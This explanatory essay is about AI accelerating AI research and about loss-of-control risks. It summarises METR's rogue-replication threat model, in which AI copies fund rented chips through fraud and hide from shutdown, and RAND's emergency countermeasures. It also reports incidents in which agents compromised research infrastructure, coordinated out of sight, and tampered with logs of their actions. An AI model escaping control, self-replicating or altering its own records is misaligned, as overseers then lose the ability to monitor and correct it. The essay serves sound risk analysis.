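A worm has to break into other people's computers to spread, but an AI system might be able to pay for its own. A copy that rented a machine would look like an ordinary customer, and there would be no victim to notice a break-in. The number of copies would then depend less on how many machines were vulnerable than on how much money the copies could earn.

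### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, described how a few such copies might grow into a large population in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The scenario has four stages:

1. A capable model spreads beyond its developer's control, because the developer publishes its weights, somebody steals them, or the model copies them out.
2. Copies begin to act without human control, either because somebody deliberately sets them loose or because they pursue goals of their own.
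3. They earn money and use it to rent or buy more chips.
4. They spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, so that authorities cannot find and shut down all of them.

METR found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AI copies growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It considered what would happen if the copies captured 5 percent of the market for "business email compromise", in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and persuade a company to send them money. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion of such losses in 2023, so 5 percent would be about $145 million. At one to two dollars an hour for a suitable chip, this would pay for roughly 8,000 to 16,000 chips running all year. This income could support a large population, but the population would stop growing when the fraud market did, unless the copies found other work.

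METR was unsure how much the threat model matters. It doubted that developers would let models spread so freely once they were known to be dangerous. It was also unsure whether a large population of rogue AIs would do much more harm than smaller-scale rogue AI activity.

Critics add that rogue copies would have to compete with people. Criminals could use the same models for the same frauds, and they already have bank accounts, false identities and accomplices. Honest businesses using AI would have better chips and wouldn't need to hide. The few companies that control most of the advanced chips would probably sell and rent new ones more carefully once they knew about the threat, leaving the rogue copies with older hardware while everyone else's AI improved. Taking over the world would also require far more than the skills needed to run scams and rent servers.

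These objections are strong reasons to expect a rogue population to stay small or fall behind, but weaker reasons to expect that people could delete every copy. Some defenders of the threat model make the more modest claim that people couldn't. Conficker supports that claim, since it survived for years with no intelligence and no help from its authors. But Conficker ran on infected computers without paying for them. A copy on a rented machine disappears if its bill goes unpaid, so authorities could reduce the population by cutting off its income, without having to find the computers it runs on.

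Survival is only part of what makes a loss of control serious. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale by Stix and colleagues on which the worst cases are both severe and persistent. Slammer caused severe but mostly brief disruption, while the abandoned copies of Conficker persisted and did little. A small rogue AI population could also persist for years while doing little, though it would become much more dangerous if it found a way to improve.

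### RAND's options for a worldwide emergency

If copies of a rogue AI had spread around the world and people could not remove them one at a time, governments might consider attacking the computers or networks it depended on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three options: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialised "tool AI" that would fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found none of them reliable and expected all to do great damage.

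A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The effect on any particular modern computer is hard to predict, so some copies of the AI would probably survive. The explosion might also disable hospitals, power grids and the defenders' own equipment. Other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of an attack and retaliate.

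Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch, and the operators of its tens of thousands of networks would all have to cooperate. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses would stop most people from using the web, but a program that had stored the addresses could still connect. Even a complete shutdown would only slow the spread. Infected machines would stay infected, and copies could spread over the internet again when connections came back. A shutdown would also delay fixes, as disconnection did in 1988, and cause enormous economic damage.

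A tool AI could hunt for rogue copies or occupy the computers they needed. A worm called Welchia, released in August 2003, is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. A defensive AI capable of defeating a rogue one would be much more powerful than Welchia, and people would have to be able to control it too.

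RAND's analysis is about last resorts, so it doesn't show that people would fail to contain a rogue AI earlier. Defenders dealt with the worms mainly by patching software, blocking traffic and taking over the addresses that the copies relied on. Against an AI model, they could also exploit its need for chips, electricity and money. These measures all work best while there are few copies, so early detection is very valuable.

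Governments would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Moore and colleagues could not identify Slammer's author even though they had the worm's complete code. An attack by AI agents might look much like one by a foreign government, and a government that guessed wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

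## What AI companies report about AI doing their research

The self-improving programs in published experiments change only small parts of themselves. Inside the largest AI companies, models now help with nearly every step of building their successors, so a version of Good's loop may already be running, though people still take part in it. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies, which decide what to publish and want to look both advanced and careful.

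### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the best-known figure, that AI's share of the code approved for the company's main codebase rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

A later measure, closer to research, is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

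OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents spend working, including time spent on bad ideas. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

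Google discloses less. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it reports using AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

People still make most decisions about what to work on. High-level planning accounts for a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, and over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

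Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments it had chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

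### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes five days instead of 50, but the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and is about 1.8 times faster overall. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks that Thorstad uses to argue against the singularity hypothesis.

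| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI makes it ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If Anthropic's 26 percent were the only work that AI affected, research would go at most 1.4 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, because the tasks people hand over may not be the ones that were holding them up. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

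AI can also write most of a company's code without replacing any human work. If engineers write as much as before and AI writes four times that amount, AI's share is 80 percent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

Output per person is more informative, but it has the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR researcher calculated that, under every standard economic model considered, the eightfold rise implies that researchers are more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise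 as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

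In METR's own survey of AI use, also from May, the median respondent reported working three times faster, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the work, so AI didn't save the company four years of labour.

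### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 of its employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

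The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

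Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration also comes from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

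AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gains were in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. This could explain part of the change in late 2025, but it doesn't show what is driving progress now.

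METR's tests of AI models also suggest rapid progress. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete, called their time horizon, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. METR has also reported that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. These results show that models can do more of the work, but they don't measure how much this speeds up a company's research.

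### How much faster researchers would have to work

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate that AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The update comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. The group has since brought forward its forecasts for superhuman AI.

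Researchers' work is only one driver of AI progress, so AI must have sped up that work by much more than 1.7 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates what it would take to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
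2. Better software depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore go 4 to 9 times faster.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might have to be about tenfold.

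Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But researchers disagree widely about how much faster labour speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour five times as fast would be enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had suggested that this would take a gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it was then observing.

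The second step matters most because it assumes that extra labour can partly replace experiments, which corresponds to a ρ of 0 in the standard formula for combining labour and compute. If ρ is −0.4, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times faster takes 11 to 22 times as much labour. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour is enough. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, either compute limits progress less than some estimates suggest, or AI is also helping researchers get more out of each experiment.

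### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

A company can double its pace with AI's help and still depend on hiring people and buying chips. Progress becomes self-sustaining only when AI can keep accelerating it without additional staff or chips. Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the productivity gains had not yet reached this threshold, but gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

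They base this on July work by Cunningham and colleagues. METR's assessment came later, so the gap may have narrowed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so its faster progress doesn't show how fast it would progress on fixed hardware.

If AI reaches the level of expert researchers, the amount of research labour available could rise suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. They assume that a day of expert research takes between 50,000 and 5 million tokens. If expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies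 employ.

### Whether people would notice

This loop runs on hardware that AI companies own or rent, unlike a worm, which runs on computers its author doesn't control. People can halt the loop if they notice a problem and choose to act.

Anthropic has tried to define in advance when acceleration should cause concern. Its safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August 2026, the company described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

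METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Estimating a rate of progress takes months of data and still leaves a wide margin of error, so a company can pass such a threshold long before anyone is sure it has.

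Companies also have to notice if their AI systems misbehave. A study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), found that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, and some tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Monitoring that relies on such records would be much less useful if agents learned to change them.

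### Whether companies would stop

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research, although it can still make that research safer.

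Stopping altogether would require much more. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control agreements took decades to build. One company could pause alone at any time, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who was in the lead.

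Some leaders of AI companies have still asked for restraint. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Vinge argued that competition would prevent such restraint, and Anthropic's condition that its rivals also stop suggests that competition is keeping it from stopping.

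### Limits on ability and duties to report

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI ability may increase within a given period, or requiring adequate safeguards, such as robust monitoring of automated research, before development continues. A limit on ability would directly address the speed of an explosion, but regulators would have to measure progress reliably, and METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Chan and colleagues therefore also want governments to consider requiring companies to report information of three kinds:

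- **How likely an explosion is.** Companies would report how far compute, data, training time and tasks that are hard to automate are holding up progress. They would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
- **Whether one has begun.** This would include the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
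- **How well people are overseeing the work.** Companies would explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, how they supervise them, and what incidents have occurred.

Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research, or don't specify what to report. OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Reports to governments and auditors could include details that companies won't publish for fear of helping competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

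Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go further by having independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or by placing inspectors inside companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. They also propose ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. But they warn that a government could abuse such powers if they are badly designed, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

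## Whether people still understand the software

AI now writes most of the code at some AI companies, faster than engineers can review it. People who warn of a software singularity expect that humans will stop being able to understand software. That can mean three things, each of which researchers can test.

A program is unread if nobody has looked through its code. Review records can partly show whether anyone has. It is unfollowable if competent people couldn't work out how it works even with plenty of time. *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) lists several ways to measure this, such as asking people questions about a program or having them fix its bugs. It is unpredictable if nobody can tell beforehand what it will do. Rice's theorem rules out a method that predicts the behaviour of every program, but people can still try to predict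 what a particular program will do and then run it to check.

A program can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone can read the ten rules of the record five-state busy beaver machine in a minute, but reading them doesn't reveal that the machine will run for 47 million steps. A neural network that recognises handwritten digits is very hard to follow, yet people can safely predict that it will identify a neatly written seven.

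Large programs were unread long before AI wrote any of them. According to *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Microsoft wants to replace a billion lines of code in the older languages C and C++. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 working years to read them. Programmers also build on strangers' libraries, usually without reading them. PHP, the language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, contained serious memory bugs for over a decade before a security company announced them in October 2026 (Breck-McKye, 2026, *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*).

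### Two large rewrites

AI has greatly increased the speed at which unread code can appear. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the process:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide.
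2. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on the 1,448 files, producing as many as 1,300 lines a minute.
3. Two other copies reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for ways it was wrong.
4. Further copies fixed errors until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks.

The work took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The finished change added about a million lines, which would take one person two and a half years to read at 200 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

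The new version passed every test but still had at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code. It lowered a limit on the number of file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. A comment next to the value described it as a stand-in, so a person who read it would probably have noticed the problem. Another fault was much harder to see, because the Rust line looked almost the same as the Zig line. The line was a check that also did some necessary work, and Rust removes that kind of check from the released version of a program, so the work was removed too.

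So Sumner probably accepted much of the new code unread, but it was still possible to follow. The translation kept the structure of the original, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. He works for Anthropic and was using its model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But the program is clearly in use, since the software developer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

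GitHub, the code-hosting company, did a similarly large rewrite more gradually. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI usage. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. GitHub divided the work into 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting. They averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which would take about 30 hours to read at 200 lines an hour, so the reviewers probably didn't read every line closely.

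### How well people know code that AI wrote for them

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small programming tasks. Each person wrote one program alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each program and asked the participants, who had not been told to expect this test, to find them.

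| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking | Share of found faults that people recognised from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

People knew the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but better than a stranger's. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the time they spent looking for faults. However, each task involved a single short piece of code, and some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and left the rest for later.

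The gap was larger in an experiment with AI agents, which edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users worked faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they had started with better code.

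Students who accepted the agent's edits without reviewing them answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 78 percent for those who approved each file separately. The groups had only six and seven people, and the more careful students knew more about web programming beforehand, so the difference doesn't prove that careful review improves understanding.

Other studies are less consistent. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub's Copilot sped up work on an existing program without improving people's understanding of it. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

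None of these experiments involved code that was impossible to follow. In Oertel and colleagues' test, people found two thirds of the faults in an unfamiliar program in about four minutes. However, the experiments suggest that the person responsible for a program often knows it less well if AI wrote much of it.

### Who reviews AI-written changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. But in projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29 percent of the AI-written ones and 35 percent of the human-written ones had no review. Many of the reviews came from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing only 30 percent of the AI-written pull requests and 31 percent of the human-written ones.

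About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. Some reading also goes unrecorded, since a person can read and accept a change without commenting.

People don't seem to be careless with code just because AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that its 32 participants examined code labelled as AI-written as thoroughly as other code and spent longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code.

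It is less clear how well AI can take over the reviewing. In a controlled study cited by *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. Sumner's AI reviewers did catch serious memory errors before release. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45 percent of AI-written changes that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. The difference may be partly because people choose to review the more promising changes.

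All of the GitHub figures warrant some caution. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that many studies use the same dataset but reach opposite conclusions about how large AI-written changes are and how often projects accept them.

### Engineers' warnings about fragile systems

Some engineers argue that code nobody has read is already making software unreliable. Breck-McKye points to a two-day Microsoft outage and a halt to all flights in the United States in November 2026, and describes modern software as complex systems of poor-quality parts that nobody understands as a whole. He only partly blames AI, because cloud computing and free libraries had already led programmers to stop learning the details. Companies such as Microsoft don't reveal whether AI wrote the parts that failed, so outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to these incidents.

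maevyn.codes' *The Decoherence Trap* (2026) makes a bolder argument. AI tends to add code that works locally but duplicates or conflicts with assumptions elsewhere in the program. Each later change then takes more work and has more side effects. The essay calls this "decoherence" and concludes that it rules out runaway self-improvement, because AI would get stuck in its own mess.

This is one engineer's opinion, and the conclusion is too strong. If messy code makes each improvement harder than the last, it lowers the returns to research, r, and might keep them below 1. But AI can also clean up code, as it did in several stages of the Bun rewrite. Decoherence would prevent an explosion only if AI created the mess faster than it could clean it up.

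### AI as a reader of old code

AI can also recover knowledge about a program that people never wrote down. Before translating Bun from Zig to Rust, Claude traced how long the program needed each piece of stored data and recorded the results in a table. In the Zig version, programmers had to keep track of much of this themselves. The Rust compiler can check many of the rules about how long data must be kept, so that part of the program is now easier to understand.

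Bun was a favourable case because its creator supervised the work and it already had thorough tests that didn't depend on the old language. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise any program of several million lines within months.

An AI's explanation of a program also doesn't guarantee that the reader understands it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored about the same on the comprehension questions as those who just copied the task description into their requests.

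### Reading individual neurons

Language models are more likely to be software that people can't follow, since nobody writes their weights by hand. Researchers have tried to understand them by studying single neurons, small units that each respond to some patterns in the input and influence the output. In an early attempt in 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

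Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has become much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative responses count separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when those neurons will respond.

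Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic, by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in response to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and questions about the Bible (John, the author of the fourth Gospel). The topics look unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

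People may understand each part of a calculation and still be unable to follow the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word or word fragment they process. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

Researchers also risk finding explanations that aren't real. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of interpretability's original aims was to predict what a model will do in new situations. A description that fits a neuron's past behaviour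 may not be enough for that.

Even partial understanding can reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Such models do worse on questions about hacking, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in other models.

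### Relying on a proof nobody has followed

People can sometimes rely on a result without understanding how it was reached. With a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. People have to trust the kernel and understand exactly what the theorem says, but they don't have to follow the proof.

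The same method works for software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines. Few people will read a proof that long, but they don't need to. If AI makes such proofs easy to write, people could rely on far more code that they haven't read.

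A proof that software meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That missing requirement is easy to notice for sorting, but nobody has a complete specification for "helps people and doesn't harm them". The seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

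### From incomprehension to loss of control

People can test software, prove properties of it and switch it off even if nobody understands it, so they don't automatically lose control of it when they stop understanding it.

Tests depend on somebody knowing the right answers. The Bun rewrite had an unusual advantage because the old program had already established what the new one should do. A program that does something new has no predecessor to be checked against. If AI writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the program will pass the tests despite the error.

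People can switch a system off without a specification, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. The PHP bugs went unnoticed for over a decade, even though nobody had hidden them. An AI system that concealed its faults would be harder to catch, and some OpenAI agents have already tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Switching a program off can also be disruptive once many people depend on it, unless its owner has kept an older version that still works.

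Understanding therefore matters most for noticing faults and for writing good specifications. Noticing faults is especially important in recursive self-improvement, because a fault that people miss in one version can affect how that version builds the next. An operator who notices a fault can stop the system without knowing the cause, but somebody has to find the cause before anyone can be confident that restarting it is safe.

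## What experts expect

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and growth models and historical data don't settle whether one is possible, so many people ask experts. The answers depend a good deal on who replies and how the question is worded.

### What AI researchers said between 2016 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts put the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. In one question, the researchers rated how likely a short version of the intelligence explosion argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI systems do almost all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five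 years.

Other questions were about what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Will technological progress be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
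| Will it be dramatically faster after 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people after two years? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people after 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The medians have stayed steady, but individual researchers disagree widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the first survey, states that 12 percent of researchers in 2016 found the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. The question doesn't hold hardware fixed, so somebody who accepts the argument may still doubt that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

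Small changes in wording moved other answers by years or decades. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Researchers put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away when asked for its probability by a given year, but 17 years away when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

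Only 15 percent of the people the 2023 survey reached responded. Of those 2,778 respondents, 299 answered the question about the explosion argument. People who take the subject seriously may be more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and paying respondents $50, and they found no sign of a large bias. The problem was probably worse in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that 31 percent of the people invited replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

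Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later.

### Predictions about automated AI research

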